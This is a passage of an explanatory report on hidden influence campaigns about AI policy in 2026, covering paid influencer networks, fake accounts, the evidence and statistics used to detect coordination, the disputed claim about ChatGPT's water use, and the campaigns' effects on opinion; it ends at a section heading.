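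The protesters' opposition was genuine. In July 2026 a Transformer reporter joined more than 30 people demonstrating against a data centre in Kenilworth, New Jersey, on a day of protest that Humans First had promoted. Residents had been fighting the data centre at council meetings before the group got involved. They included Democrats, Republicans and people who disliked both parties, and hardly any of those the reporter spoke to knew more about Humans First than its name.

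## How hidden campaigns are detected, and how often detection errs

The reporter in Kenilworth could tell that the protesters were genuine by talking to them, but investigators can't interview the thousands of accounts that post about AI on a busy day. They rely instead on evidence that a campaign leaves behind. Internal documents and admissions are the strongest evidence, followed by financial records, then technical traces such as tracking links, and then similarities in what accounts post and when. Accusations often begin with similar posts because these are much easier to find than financial records.

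### Internal documents and admissions

A leaked contract or email can show who ordered a campaign, what they wanted from it and how much they knew, but outsiders usually wait a long time for one. Fossil fuel companies' documents on climate change came out through lawsuits, freedom-of-information requests and researchers who had access to the originals, according to *Disinformation as an obstructionist strategy in climate change mitigation*, a review of earlier studies. The documents showed that ExxonMobil, Chevron, BP, Shell and others had taken part for decades in campaigns to mislead the public through trade associations and front groups.

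Lawsuits and freedom-of-information requests miss a lot. A lawsuit produces only documents that bear on the case, and most campaigns never lead to a lawsuit. A freedom-of-information request covers government records, so it might turn up a company's email to an official but not its instructions to a public relations firm.

Journalists can sometimes get documents sooner from the people a campaign tries to recruit. While investigating Build American AI's influencer campaign, Taylor Lorenz obtained sample messages the group had written for creators. One of them, in an extract reposted by the Tech Oversight Project, began "I just learned that China is trying really hard to beat the US". It is hard to think of an innocent reason for a political group to script a personal discovery for a creator to present as her own. Several other creators confirmed receiving similar offers.

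Insiders can also describe how paid campaigns generally work. In IBTimes UK's *MAGA Influencers Allegedly Use Secret Group Chats Named After Trump Shooting*, Ashley St Clair, an influencer with more than a million followers on X, said that Republican operatives run platforms where influencers choose messages to promote for a flat fee or a payment per click. Her account makes paid campaigns more plausible, but it can't show that anyone paid for a particular post.

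In October 2026, 35 percent of the TikTok influencers in NewsGuard's sting, *Pay to Say* (2026), agreed to promote midterm candidates without disclosing the payment. The result is evidence of how many influencers would take such money, but it doesn't show how many real sponsors are offering it.

An admission often settles only what the speaker admits. Build American AI admitted that a vendor ran the "John Doomer" account, but people still disagree about who knew about it.

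### Financial filings and ad libraries

A super PAC's filings show who gave it money and whom it paid, but the public may be unable to trace the money any further, as happened with the two Delaware companies in the Leading the Future network.

Filings reveal even less about dark-money groups. Build American AI has said it holds $50 million in cash, according to *The propaganda campaign to convince you to love data centers* (Ecarma, 2026). A nonprofit's yearly tax return shows its total income, but the public copy leaves out most donors' names and may not appear until long after the election the group was trying to influence.

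In July 2026 the Office of Rep. Gooden (2026) wrote to the Justice Department asking it to check whether foreign-linked groups involved in AI advocacy had broken disclosure laws. These include the Foreign Agents Registration Act, which requires people who do political work for foreign interests to register. A missing registration doesn't show whether a group is hiding a foreign sponsor or has none.

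Ad libraries are archives in which online platforms list the ads they have sold. Researchers can search them by advertiser to find its ads, their dates and often a rough audience size. This data can reveal a lot about advertisers outside politics. Fortune (2026) reported that Online Risk Labs, a Czech nonprofit, examined posts by "Ya Lili", an apparently fake creator who promoted the shopping site Temu and gave her location as "England, Birmingham, MO, United States". Temu had boosted her posts in about 109,500 ad campaigns over 16 months, or roughly 225 a day, and people had seen them more than a billion times.

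The researchers could count those campaigns because Temu paid the platform to spread the posts. If a sponsor pays only the influencer, the platform sells no ad, so the post doesn't appear in its ad library. Sponsors usually pay for undisclosed political posts this way, so investigators have to look for other evidence.

### Urban Legend's tracked links

A sponsor that pays influencers by results has to count those results, and the counting can leave public traces. The most detailed AI case is in Philip Dowdell's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, published in November 2026 by Model Republic, which belongs to Tyler Johnston's group, The Midas Project. The article investigates Urban Legend, a marketing firm that pays right-wing influencers to share links.

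When someone clicks one of these links, three things usually happen:

1. A shortened bit.ly link in the influencer's post opens.
2. It sends the reader's browser to an address at mycreator.studio, which includes a code for the influencer and the campaign.
3. Almost instantly, that address sends the browser on to the promoted article.

Dowdell searched X for posts whose links went through mycreator.studio and found more than 8,000, most of them unrelated to AI. Counting each promoted page as one campaign, Dowdell identified at least two dozen about AI, which more than 80 influencers had shared over more than a year. Many of the promoted articles attacked Anthropic and OpenAI as "woke" or defended Nvidia's chip sales to China.

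There is good evidence that mycreator.studio belongs to Urban Legend. In 2022, WIRED identified exc.to as another web address the firm used, and exc.to links were already passing through mycreator.studio in 2021. One influencer who told WIRED about a contract with Urban Legend had used such links. Many of the links also lead to pages whose web addresses tag "urban_legend" as the source of the visit, and Dowdell found none that listed only a different firm.

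Dowdell also had evidence about payment. An old copy of the code for Urban Legend's website contained its contract with influencers, which promised them fees for "Conversions", such as clicks, sign-ups or donations. An influencer who had shared more than a hundred of the tracked links posted an invitation to become a "paid influencer", with a link to join Urban Legend.

Some of the articles were probably paid for too. The site Trending Politics filed four of its five promoted pieces as "Sponsored" or "Sponsored Plus". Upward News, which sells articles as advertising, ran an unsigned piece praising the chip sales, and Urban Legend's first link to it appeared within two and a half hours.

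#### Why the links don't identify the client

The code in the link lets Urban Legend identify which influencer to pay, but it doesn't need to include the client's name. That name would be in a contract or an invoice, which a reader's browser never loads. An article in favour of Nvidia's sales could have been paid for by Nvidia, an investor, a political group that supports President Trump's policy, or a news site that wanted more visitors.

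Dowdell found better evidence for one client, Build American AI, which was mentioned in a campaign post labeled as an ad. Dowdell also connected some campaigns to Innovation Council Action, partly because they promoted articles by its adviser Jordan Schachtel. Those promotions are weaker evidence, because anyone can pay to promote somebody else's article.

Three of the promoted articles favoured caution about AI. Urban Legend has a wide range of clients, and some of its campaigns conflict with each other. Attributing every Urban Legend link about AI to AI industry funding would therefore probably be wrong in a few cases.

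The method also can't find a paid post that contains no link, and Urban Legend can switch to a new tracking address now that Dowdell has published the old one. The search would also pick up an unpaid fan who copied an influencer's link, although the copied link would contain the influencer's code. Since Urban Legend pays by results, an influencer whose link nobody clicked may have earned nothing. Dowdell's statement that the influencers had "likely been paid" is therefore about right. Urban Legend declined to comment.

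Other outlets soon dropped the word "likely" from their headlines. Within a week, TechRadar had covered the investigation under the headline *Influencers were paid to back Donald Trump's Nvidia AI chip export* (Udinmwen, 2026). Cybernews called its article *Paid influencers pushed Nvidia's China chip sales while attacking AI critics* (Radauskas, 2026), though it used "allegedly" in the summary. Both outlets were reporting Dowdell's work, but a reader who finds all three articles might think that three newsrooms had confirmed the payments.

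#### The fake accounts that defended Nvidia

Six days before Dowdell's article, Johnston described a different kind of network in Model Republic's *Hundreds of fake accounts defended Jensen Huang and attacked lawmakers*. More than 400 accounts, mostly posing as ordinary Americans, had posted thousands of times since November 2025, generally siding with Nvidia on chip exports. After a damaging news report about Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, six of the accounts defended him in nearly the same words.

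X listed about 80 percent of the accounts as being in the United States, but for nearly all of those it warned that the location might be wrong. That warning often means the user is connecting through another country, though a traveller or someone who values privacy could also get it. It is much harder to explain innocently why hundreds of accounts with the warning share the same opinions and phrases.

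Johnston traced the network to an Israeli influence operation that says it has gone out of business. He did not identify the client. Nvidia told him it had recently learned of the accounts and had tried without success to find out who was behind them. The network also supported one side in Sudan's civil war, so its operators seem to work for several clients. Nvidia would have benefited from the posts about chips, but so would others who wanted the sales to go ahead.

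### The posts against the AI OVERWATCH Act

When investigators have no tracking link, they can compare the posts. On January 15, 2026, the day after Trump formally approved the sale of Nvidia's H200 chips to China, conservative influencers on X began attacking the AI OVERWATCH Act, a bill that would let Congress review and block sales of advanced AI chips to America's adversaries. Two days later, Johnston asked in Model Republic's *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill* whether someone was paying the influencers.

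Johnston quoted posts that 12 accounts had made over about 27 hours and counted the similarities:

- Eight accounts wrote about winning or losing the AI race.
- Seven wrote that the bill would strip Trump of power.
- Three named Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House.
- Two used the phrase "Democrats and their Deep State partners".
- Two misspelled "AI" in the bill's name in the same way, with a lowercase L in place of the capital I.

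Many people in Washington talk about an AI race, so that similarity is almost no evidence of a common source. The misspelling is much stronger evidence because people rarely make it. Several accounts also wrongly blamed the bill on Democrats, although a Republican, Brian Mast, had introduced it and all its cosponsors were Republicans. Shared mistakes are better evidence of a common source than shared facts, since two people who look up a bill separately should both get its sponsor right.

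But as Johnston acknowledged, people could have copied the common source without being paid. Political groups often send talking points to friendly commentators, who copy them because they agree.

He suspected Influenceable. The Texas Tribune (2023) had reported that the company recruits young conservatives to promote films and political campaigns without disclosing its business relationship with them. Six of the 12 accounts appeared to be connected to the company's earlier campaigns. In February, Johnston added in *Another AI bill, another suspiciously coordinated influencer campaign* that one of the six belonged to a recruiter for the company, but he wrote that this was still not "a smoking gun".

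Johnston asked Influenceable, Nvidia and the nine influencers he could reach about the OVERWATCH posts, and none of them answered. He sent the questions on a Friday night and published the next day, so their silence means little. One of the influencers, Laura Loomer, has strongly denied that anyone pays her for posts.

The February article was about seven similar posts by five accounts, all attacking a Florida bill to regulate data centres. Johnston noted that the posts also appeared within 27 hours of each other. That timing is weak evidence, because the length of the window depends on which posts he counted as the first and last.

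Neither article had a comparison group. Johnston picked out the phrases after reading the posts, and almost any dozen partisan posts about one bill will share some phrases. He could have checked whether the similarities were unusual by counting shared phrases in conservative posts about another bill that nobody had paid to defeat.

### Finding accounts that post together

Researchers looking for coordination on a larger scale start by connecting any two accounts that share the same link or text within a short time of each other, such as a minute. It is difficult to work out how many connections in the resulting network would have appeared by chance.

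Suppose 1,000 people each share the same news story at a random time during one day. The chance that two particular people share it within a minute of each other is about 1 in 720. But 1,000 people make 499,500 pairs, so nearly 700 pairs will match by chance. If they all share three stories this way, the chance that a particular pair matches on all three is about 1 in 373 million, so almost certainly no pair will. Repeated matches are therefore much better evidence of coordination than a single match.

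Real people don't post at random times, because they react to the same news and to each other. So it's better to compare suspicious accounts with real users than with a calculation like this one. Schoch, Keller and colleagues (2022), in *Coordination patterns reveal online political astroturfing across the world*, did this for campaigns that Twitter had exposed, such as those of the Russian Internet Research Agency, and one by South Korea's secret service that Twitter had missed. Their method has four steps:

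1. Collect the accounts' posts.
2. Connect two accounts if they posted the same text, or passed on the same post by someone else, within one minute.
3. Flag every account that has at least one connection.
4. Repeat this with ordinary users from the same country, including some who used the same hashtags as the campaign, and see how many of them the method flags.

On average, the method caught 74 percent of the accounts in a campaign. For the Russian agency's American campaign, it caught more than 80 percent while wrongly flagging around 1 percent of ordinary users. Schoch and colleagues think it works because the people posting are employees, who have little reason to write something original if nobody is checking, so they copy. They also tend to post during weekday office hours.

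A genuine movement could look coordinated too, so the researchers tested the method on a German campaign in which people encouraged each other to get vaccinated against COVID-19. Participants posted the same text at the same moment about as rarely as random users did. People in a genuine movement usually pass a message along over hours or days and change it as they go.

The 74 percent figure is probably too optimistic for undetected campaigns. Twitter had already identified nearly all of the accounts in the study, and it may have found them partly because they were badly hidden. *Inductive detection of influence operations via graph learning* found that accounts in Chinese and Iranian operations exposed in 2019 shared the same links at nearly the same time only slightly more often than comparison accounts, or no more often. A one-minute rule would have missed most of these accounts. Later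 operations from both countries were easier to spot.

Flagged accounts can also belong to innocent people. DFRLab's *Suspicious network's copypasta replies to Sudanese paramilitary group's tweets* (2023) described more than 200 accounts that had pasted identical praise under a militia's posts. The researchers thought the accounts might have been hijacked, in which case their original owners were victims. Operations also try to draw in real users, according to *Evidence of inter-state coordination amongst state-backed information operations*, so a network often contains both organisers and people who agreed with them. St Clair described smaller American influencers mistaking an organised wave of posts for genuine agreement. If they join in, they will look like part of the campaign.

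AI is making copied text less useful as evidence. Older networks of fake accounts could be detected because they repeated the same text, as The Regulatory Review's *The Regulatory Vacuum in AI-Amplified Influence Operations* (2026) explains, but a language model can write every post differently. A New York Times investigation, summarised by The Jerusalem Post, found that groups in China, Iran and Israel had released thousands of AI-run accounts. In June 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had stopped a Chinese operation that was using ChatGPT to write posts about subjects including AI policy and data centres. OpenAI could look at its own records of what people asked ChatGPT to write, but outside researchers don't have access to them. Researchers have even less evidence if the operators run an open model on their own computers.

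### Corporate money and the language of climate groups

Researchers can also compare many years of writing to see whether groups with corporate funders write differently from similar groups without them. The sociologist Justin Farrell (2016) did this for organisations that disputed climate change. According to a World Economic Forum summary (2015), his data covered 4,556 people, their ties to 164 organisations, and 40,785 texts about climate change that those organisations produced from 1993 to 2013.

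Farrell found that groups with corporate funding were more likely to have produced texts that would polarise the public, and that they concentrated on different themes from the other groups. He also measured how closely the organisations' writing resembled news coverage and politicians' speeches, using a quantity called cosine similarity:

cos(A, B) = (A · B) / (‖A‖ ‖B‖)

A and B are lists of numbers that represent two texts, which in the simplest version are word counts. Suppose one text uses "uncertain" three times and "economy" four times, while another uses "uncertain" four times and "economy" three times. Multiplying the matching counts and adding the results gives 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24. Each list has a length of √(3² + 4²) = 5, so the similarity is 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96. Two texts with no words in common score 0. Farrell first compressed the word counts so that texts about the same subject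 could match even if they used different words.

The language of journalists and politicians was more similar to that of groups with ties to major corporate funders than to that of other groups. The money may have bought influence, but companies may also have chosen to fund groups that already wrote well and had good connections. The similarity also doesn't show who copied whom.

This kind of research requires knowing who funded whom. *Computer-assisted classification of contrarian claims about climate change* later tried to link donations to the specific claims that conservative think tanks made, but so much funding data was missing that only 14 observations remained. The dark-money groups on both sides would make a similar study of AI groups just as difficult.

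### Why many flagged accounts are innocent

Suppose 10,000 accounts post about an AI bill, and someone is paying 80 of them. A test catches 90 percent of the paid accounts and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. These rates are slightly better than those Schoch and colleagues achieved against the Russian agency. The test will flag 72 paid accounts (90 percent of 80) and about 99 unpaid ones (1 percent of 9,920). Only 42 percent of the flags will be right, because unpaid accounts outnumber paid ones 124 to 1.

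A second test can solve most of the problem if it is just as good and makes its mistakes independently. Each flag multiplies the odds that an account is paid by the same number:

new odds = old odds × (0.90 / 0.01) = old odds × 90

The odds start at 1 to 124. One flag raises them to 90 to 124, and a second raises them to 8,100 to 124, or a probability of about 98 percent.

| Accounts flagged by | Paid | Unpaid | Share of flags that are right |
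|---|---|---|---|
| The first test | 72 | 99 | 42% |
| Both tests, if their mistakes are independent | 65 | 1 | 98% |
| Both tests, if the second repeats half of the first one's mistakes | 65 | 50 | 57% |

Requiring both flags misses about 15 of the 80 paid accounts. The last row is more worrying, because two tests are often wrong about the same accounts. In the OVERWATCH case, the similar wording and the past connections to Influenceable are probably not independent evidence. People who promoted the same conservative films probably follow each other and get the same talking points, so an unpaid enthusiast could easily match on both. A payment record or a tracking link would be a much better second test.

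The share of flags that are right also depends on how common paid accounts are. If 1,000 of the 10,000 accounts were paid, 91 percent of the first test's flags would be right. Paid posting is probably more common among political influencers than among ordinary users, and NewsGuard's sting suggests that many influencers are willing to do it. An accusation against a professional influencer is therefore more likely to be right than an accusation against an ordinary user based on the same evidence.

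Estimates of how much of a debate is fake have a similar problem. Zimmermann (2026), in *Inauthentic social media activity sought to sow distrust in midterms, report finds*, reported a figure from Cyabra, a company that sells tools for detecting fake accounts. It estimated that 18.7 percent of X posts about five midterm races on Election Day came from inauthentic accounts. If that is simply the share of posts its tools flagged, the true share would be

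true share = (flagged share − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

Readers can't interpret an estimate of how many posts are inauthentic without knowing how often the detection tool is wrong. Suppose a tool flags about 19 percent of all posts and catches 90 percent of the inauthentic ones. About 20 percent of all posts are inauthentic if the tool wrongly flags 1 percent of genuine posts, but only about 5 percent are if it wrongly flags 15 percent of genuine posts.

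### A scale of proof

Professional investigators often state how sure they are. Alethea, a company that investigates online threats, attributed a network of X accounts to a Russian influence operation with "moderate confidence". Part of its evidence was that some accounts changed their behaviour around the day in September 2024 when the US Justice Department published an affidavit about the Russian firm Alethea suspected.

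The evidence in the AI cases can be graded in a similar way, from facts that are merely consistent with a hidden campaign to an admission by the people responsible.

| Grade | Evidence | AI cases |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent with | A hidden campaign would explain it, but so would ordinary behaviour | Industry coordination of the September 2026 backlash; Nvidia as the client of the fake accounts |
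| Suggestive | The posts probably have a common source, but nobody has shown that it paid for them | The posts against the AI OVERWATCH Act and the Florida data centre bill |
| Probable | Several separate traces lead to the same vendor or operator | Urban Legend's payments to influencers |
| Documented | Records or instructions identify who paid or gave the orders | Build American AI's campaign about Chinese AI; the payments to the Delaware companies |
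| Admitted | The group responsible confirms it | The "John Doomer" account; the use of Acutus by a Leading the Future vendor |

Each grade applies to one claim, and a case can involve several claims. Urban Legend probably organised the campaign for Nvidia's chip sales. Nvidia benefited from the campaign, which is consistent with Nvidia having paid for it but does not show that it did.

The grade given to evidence can also change. The evidence connecting the site Acutus to the super PAC Leading the Future was suggestive at best until the super PAC confirmed that one of its vendors had used the site.

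## Data-centre water use: was a weak argument planted?

Nobody has produced evidence that an AI company planted the well-known claim that ChatGPT uses a bottle of water to answer one question. Researchers and journalists published the main versions of the claim under their own names, so its history is fairly easy to follow. It does look like the kind of argument a company might want its critics to make, because the figure is badly out of date and AI companies can easily refute it.

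### From thirty answers per bottle to one

Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Making AI Less "Thirsty"*, estimated how much water AI evaporates. Many data centres evaporate water to cool their computers, and most of the power plants that supply them evaporate water too. For one request to a chatbot, the calculation is

water = energy × (cooling water per kWh + overhead × power-plant water per kWh)

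The overhead is the electricity the building uses for anything other than computing. A request to GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, took about 0.004 kWh. A later version of the paper used average figures for Microsoft's US data centres, which give 0.004 × (0.55 + 1.17 × 3.142) = 0.017 litres. At that rate, a half-litre bottle would cover about 30 answers. The number would be about 10 in Washington state and 70 in Ireland, because power plants in different places use very different amounts of water.

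In 2024 *The Washington Post* published a much higher estimate from Shaolei Ren, one of the paper's four researchers, that the newer model GPT-4 used slightly more than a bottle of water to write a 100-word email. Masley's *I might have found the specific way* puts this at about 30 times Ren's estimate for GPT-3 and argues that it came from a miscalculation. Ren has not accepted that. He told Sentient, for *Everyone’s Talking About ChatGPT’s Water Use*, that the figure was the best estimate possible at the time but "should not be used to describe general AI/ChatGPT or today’s optimized systems".

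| Source of estimate | What it covers | Water |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, for GPT-3 | One medium-length answer, including electricity | 7 to 48 ml |
| Ren, for GPT-4 in 2024 | One 100-word email | 519 ml |
| Sam Altman of OpenAI, 2025 | An "average" ChatGPT query, with no method given | 0.3 ml |
| Google, 2025 | A typical request to its Gemini chatbot, cooling only | 0.26 ml |
| EcoLogits, a group that tracks AI's energy use, 2026 | One email from ChatGPT | 6 ml |

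The two lowest figures come from companies. *Expert Assessment* (2025) points out that Google left out the water that power plants use, which made up 87 percent of the GPT-3 estimate for an average US data centre. The computing researcher Jonathan Koomey told WIRED (2025) that leaving it out is fair because people seldom count it for other industries. Even the EcoLogits figure is only about 1 percent of a bottle. Masley estimated in a podcast interview, *Data Centers Are Fine, Actually* (Bateman and Masley, 2026), that a person would need to send 200 to 1,000 prompts to raise their water use by 1 percent.

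### Karen Hao's correction

The biggest mistake appeared in *Empire of AI*, a bestseller by the journalist Karen Hao. The book said that a data centre Google had proposed in Cerrillos, Chile, could need more than a thousand times as much water as the local population. Andy Masley, who ran an effective altruism group in Washington and checked claims about AI and the environment on his blog, questioned the number.

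Hao (2025) traced the error to a Chilean government document that had labelled cubic metres as litres, and published a correction with the arithmetic. Google had told the government that the data centre could use 169 litres a second, or 5.33 billion litres a year. The city's 88,000 residents used 5.10 billion litres in 2019, so the correct ratio of the data centre's potential use to the residents' use was 1.045.

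Masley, in *Empire of AI is wildly misleading about AI water use*, puts the ratio at 0.22. Hao's figure is the maximum Google could have drawn, and data centres usually use less. Hao kept the maximum because researchers don't agree on how much to subtract for an unbuilt data centre, and because companies sometimes ask for more water later. Google dropped the project in 2024.

Hao also corrected her book's description of a forecast for the whole industry. Li and colleagues had projected that AI would withdraw 4.2 to 6.6 billion cubic metres of water in 2027, about half of what the United Kingdom withdraws in a year. The book said AI could "consume" that much. But power plants return most of the water they withdraw, and the researchers expected only about an eleventh of the total to evaporate.

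### What survives

US data centres consumed about 66 billion litres of water for cooling in 2023, less than 1 percent of the national total, according to Knowable Magazine's *How Much of a Problem Is AI’s Water Use*. Li and colleagues cite a US government-backed projection that this could double or quadruple by 2028. A Cornell University group expects 731 to 1,125 billion litres a year by 2030, but its figure includes water used to generate electricity, so it isn't comparable with the 66 billion.

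National totals don't show whether a particular town will run short of water. *Beyond the Last Truffula Tree* (2026) reports that the West and Southwest have about 20 percent of US servers but around 70 percent of the industry's water-scarcity footprint, a measure that gives more weight to water used in dry places. In Texas, data centres now account for less than 1 percent of water demand, and researchers there estimate that this will rise to 3 to 9 percent by 2040. Sarah Porter, a water policy expert at Arizona State University, told Axios that the overall projections are "not eyebrow-raising" but cautioned that totals can hide local effects (*Water joins energy as top AI flashpoint*, 2026).

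Secrecy makes local effects harder to judge. An Oregon city spent months in court trying to keep a newspaper from learning how much water a Google data centre used. *AI is thirsty* (Kapanadze, 2026) reports that lobbyists for Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta persuaded the European Commission to keep data centres' water figures secret. Bad estimates persist more easily when companies withhold the real numbers.

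The water argument is therefore strongest when it is about local supply, and the bottle figure adds nothing to that case. A big data centre that cools by evaporation can strain the supply in a dry area, and residents should know how much water it will use before officials approve it.

### Four explanations

| Explanation | Traces it should leave | What people have found |
|---|---|---|
| The claim spread unaided | A public origin, then repetition by outlets with no common sponsor | Plenty |
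| Critics promoted it in good faith | Signed statements, and corrections when someone finds a mistake | Plenty |
| The industry planted or boosted it | Payments, instructions to contractors, or fake activists posting about water | Nothing public |
| Foreign actors boosted it | Foreign accounts posing as Americans and posting about water, early enough to matter | Real operations, but long after the claim had spread |

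Ordinary news coverage explains much of the spread. Syed (2023) interviewed Li and colleagues in April 2023 for *The Secret Water Footprint of AI Technology*, and *The Guardian* and *Forbes* later repeated the bottle figure. During the California wildfires, Thier (2025) told readers in *California wildfires raise alarm on water-guzzling AI like ChatGPT* that one email a week would take 27 litres of water a year. Something similar had happened before ChatGPT existed. Masley describes a 2019 estimate of the carbon emissions from training one AI model that was about 90 times too high. Researchers often cited the paper that corrected it, but the press barely covered the correction.

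Water also makes a good story. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Why the AI Water Issue Has Nothing to Do With Water* argues that everyone values water, anyone can picture it, and people can object to wasting it without understanding AI. That seems right, but the essay's further claim that critics are competing for moral status is speculation.

Many critics clearly believed what they said. Hao, a bestselling author, published an embarrassing correction, and more than 230 environmental groups signed a letter to Congress warning that data centres threatened water security. The claim could have spread among sincere critics without help, and that would explain everything known about its rise.

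The evidence that the argument was planted is much weaker. The water-use claim began with named academics who published their method, so a company could at most have boosted it later. Industry contractors have run hidden campaigns, but the posts journalists quoted from these campaigns, including those by "John Doomer", were about other subjects. SEJ's *The Data Center Industry’s PR Blitz Is Backfiring* (August 2026) highlighted a report on a front group that praised data centres without naming its backer, which is the opposite of spreading fears about them.

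The industry also had little motive to plant the water argument. Concerns about water helped end Amazon's Project Blue in Tucson, according to Caltech. A company would be foolish to fund an objection that was making the industry lose building sites.

The water-use claim most likely spread without a hidden sponsor, helped by critics who believed it. The idea that the industry planted it stays at the lowest grade on the scale of proof used for the other AI cases, though a leaked document could change that. The only evidence for planting is that a weak argument from critics can be useful to the industry.

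### Why rebutting a claim isn't evidence of planting it

The industry publicly attacked the claim. In November 2025 the leaders of the AI Infrastructure Coalition, an industry group, wrote for Fox News that data centres' water use was "Minimal and often recycled — less than America’s golf courses". In June 2026, Axios reported that Google, Amazon and Microsoft had each begun new efforts to explain their water use, while Nvidia said its latest technology could largely solve the problem.

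The golf comparison is right for the country as a whole. WIRED gives a range of 100,000 to 2 million gallons a day for an average course, and there are 16,000 courses. Even at the bottom of that range, they would use more than 30 times as much water as data centres used for cooling in 2023. But the Google data centre that used the most water in 2024, in Iowa, used 2.7 million gallons a day, which is above WIRED's range for an average course. Former senator Kyrsten Sinema, who co-wrote the article, was also promoting an Arizona data centre whose neighbours were worried about water, and a national total doesn't show how much one data centre would affect the people near it.

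A company will want to rebut a false and damaging claim whether or not it planted the claim, so having a reply ready is no evidence of planting. Agreeing with the industry isn't evidence of being paid by it either. The coalition shared one of Masley's posts about energy prices, but that doesn't show that it paid him, and he denies taking industry money.

### The accusation against China

In June 2026 several groups allied with the AI industry accused China-linked accounts of stirring up opposition to data centres. Axios' *China fueling U.S. data center resistance, AI groups claim* reports that the groups included the trade association NetChoice and Innovation Council Action. They admitted that they couldn't say exactly how many posts came from China or its proxies.

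They offered examples from accounts in South Asia, Africa and Poland, and from two Facebook pages run from Bangladesh, "Indiana Life" and "Kansas Life". One post described water pressure collapsing near a Meta data centre in Georgia. None of the examples came from an account in China, and Axios found that at least two of the posts drew on real news. Tim Donaghy of Greenpeace USA replied that corporations always blame "outside agitators" when they want to dodge criticism.

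In WIRED's *China Didn't Make People Hate Data Centers*, Graphika, a company that analyses social media, said Americans were leading the online opposition to data centres. It had been tracking the subject for a year and had found two possible exceptions: a network of accounts with AI-generated faces that occasionally mentioned US technology companies, and Facebook pages whose administrators were often in Bangladesh. The pages may have existed only to make money.

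OpenAI's *“Data Center Bandwagon” Campaign* (2026) documents a Chinese influence operation. Its operators, probably at a private company working for Chinese provincial governments, used ChatGPT to write comments and draw comics while posing as Americans. Their posts blamed data centres for higher electricity bills. The report does not mention water, and OpenAI found no sign that the posts had reached a wide audience. OpenAI needs data centres, so it had little reason to play the operation down.

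In August, X announced that it had found a Chinese bot farm of about 200,000 accounts, 200 of which had posted about American AI and energy policy. Darren Linvill, a disinformation researcher at Clemson University, searched for a hashtag visible in X's screenshots. TNW's *X said Chinese bots fuelled the data centre backlash. A researcher checked* reports that he found 90 posts, all from January, and at least 59 accounts with no engagement. His search could have missed posts without that hashtag. Linvill also concluded that X and OpenAI had found the same campaign, so their announcements shouldn't count as separate evidence.

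Other foreign governments joined in. Alethea counted about 700 mentions of anti-data-centre stories in Chinese, Russian and Iranian state media in the first half of 2026, and found a Russian operation inventing stories about particular sites. It still concluded that foreign states "did not create this grievance".

The accusation grew anyway. According to Radcliffe's *Ted Cruz Blames China for Data Center Water Fears*, Senator Ted Cruz said on his podcast in November that "China is paying money to convince you" to fear for your water. His co-host mentioned hundreds of thousands of bots working against data centres. If he meant X's announcement, the number was 200, and the posts Linvill found were mostly links and cartoons about electricity.

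### Did the weak claim hurt stronger criticism?

Masley worries about the dangers of advanced AI himself, and he thinks bad arguments about water make those dangers harder to address. *The Ocean in the Chatbot* quotes him complaining that critics dilute a serious point about surveillance by adding that the technology uses a drop of water. He also argues that people who think chatbots are wasteful may refuse to try them, and so never see how capable they have become. Another of his concerns is that politicians might look tough on AI by banning data centres and then leave the models unregulated. He calls these views speculative and says he is deeply unsure about the overall effect.

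Opposition to data centres grew even after the water figures were corrected. TechSpot's *71% of Americans now oppose data centers near their homes* reports that opposition to local construction rose from 47 percent in late 2025 to 70 percent in a May 2026 Gallup poll. Hao's correction and WIRED's article about it came out near the start of that period. Water and energy were the reasons people mentioned most in the May poll, so concern about water may well have led people to oppose data centres.

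Water was rarely their only reason, though. In a poll of 6,872 voters by the consultancy Milltown Partners, about half worried about local environmental damage, but more cited household finances (Fortune, 2026). In the University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Project*, close to 80 percent of both supporters and opponents said all five factors on a list had influenced them. Most opponents would probably still object if they learned the bottle figure was wrong.

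It is less clear that these people will go on to worry about other AI risks. A water campaign can fill a council meeting without persuading anyone there that AI models need safety rules. Masley notes that when the news outlet Heatmap asked people to explain their opposition in their own words, very few mentioned anything like loss of control.

Some writers defend the focus on water. Prindle Institute (2026) argues that people who use other machines that need water may still fairly criticise a wasteful one, since the others may be more useful. WIRED's article treats anger about water as a judgement that AI isn't worth the resources it uses. That argument is reasonable, but it is just as strong with the correct figures. Coffin, in *Data Center Derangement Syndrome*, argues that sweeping claims distract from problems a town could fix, such as old pipes and weak disclosure rules.

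Cruz's podcast shows how the exaggeration can help defenders of data centres. He called water one of the two main arguments against data centres, said that almost every data centre uses less water than a golf course, and told listeners they were "being lied to". Someone who had believed the bottle figure and then looked it up might agree with him, and might trust the same critics less about surveillance or jobs. The polls can't show how often that happens, because they didn't measure people's views on other AI risks before and after they learned the correct figure.

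## What the campaigns have changed in opinion, elections and law

A campaign can fail to change voters' minds and still get a law weakened. It can also draw public attention to a risk without convincing anyone that the risk is real. Beliefs, attention, election results and laws can each change without the others, so a campaign's effect on each needs separate evidence.

| Outcome | Evidence that a campaign changed it |
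|---|---|
| What people believe | Opinions shift among people who saw the campaign, but not among similar people who didn't |
| What people attend to | AI rises in polls about the country's problems soon after the campaign starts, with no big news event to explain it |
| Who wins office | Candidates do better than independent forecasters expected before the money arrived |
| What becomes law | A bill's text changes after a known request, or lawmakers explain privately why they dropped it |

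Hardly any of the public evidence about AI meets these standards, although some of it comes close.

### Opinion before and after the money

Americans became uneasy about AI before the super PACs existed. The Pew Research Center regularly asks people whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more excited or more concerned. The share who said they were more concerned was 37 percent in 2021, 38 percent in December 2022, 52 percent in August 2023 and 50 percent in June 2025. The jump came in the months after ChatGPT appeared, two years before Leading the Future launched.

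In 2026 this unease became a voting issue. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) reports an NBC exit poll in which 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. Even more people cited other factors, including government corruption, the cost of living and the Iran war, according to the CAIS newsletter *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Voters can call everything on a list important, so the 56 percent doesn't show that AI decided many votes.

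The industry's groups wanted Americans to welcome domestic AI and worry about China's. Opinion moved in the other direction, and the groups at most slowed that shift. Nobody seems to have published a poll comparing people who saw the paid influencers' videos with people who didn't, so a small effect is possible.

### What one resignation did

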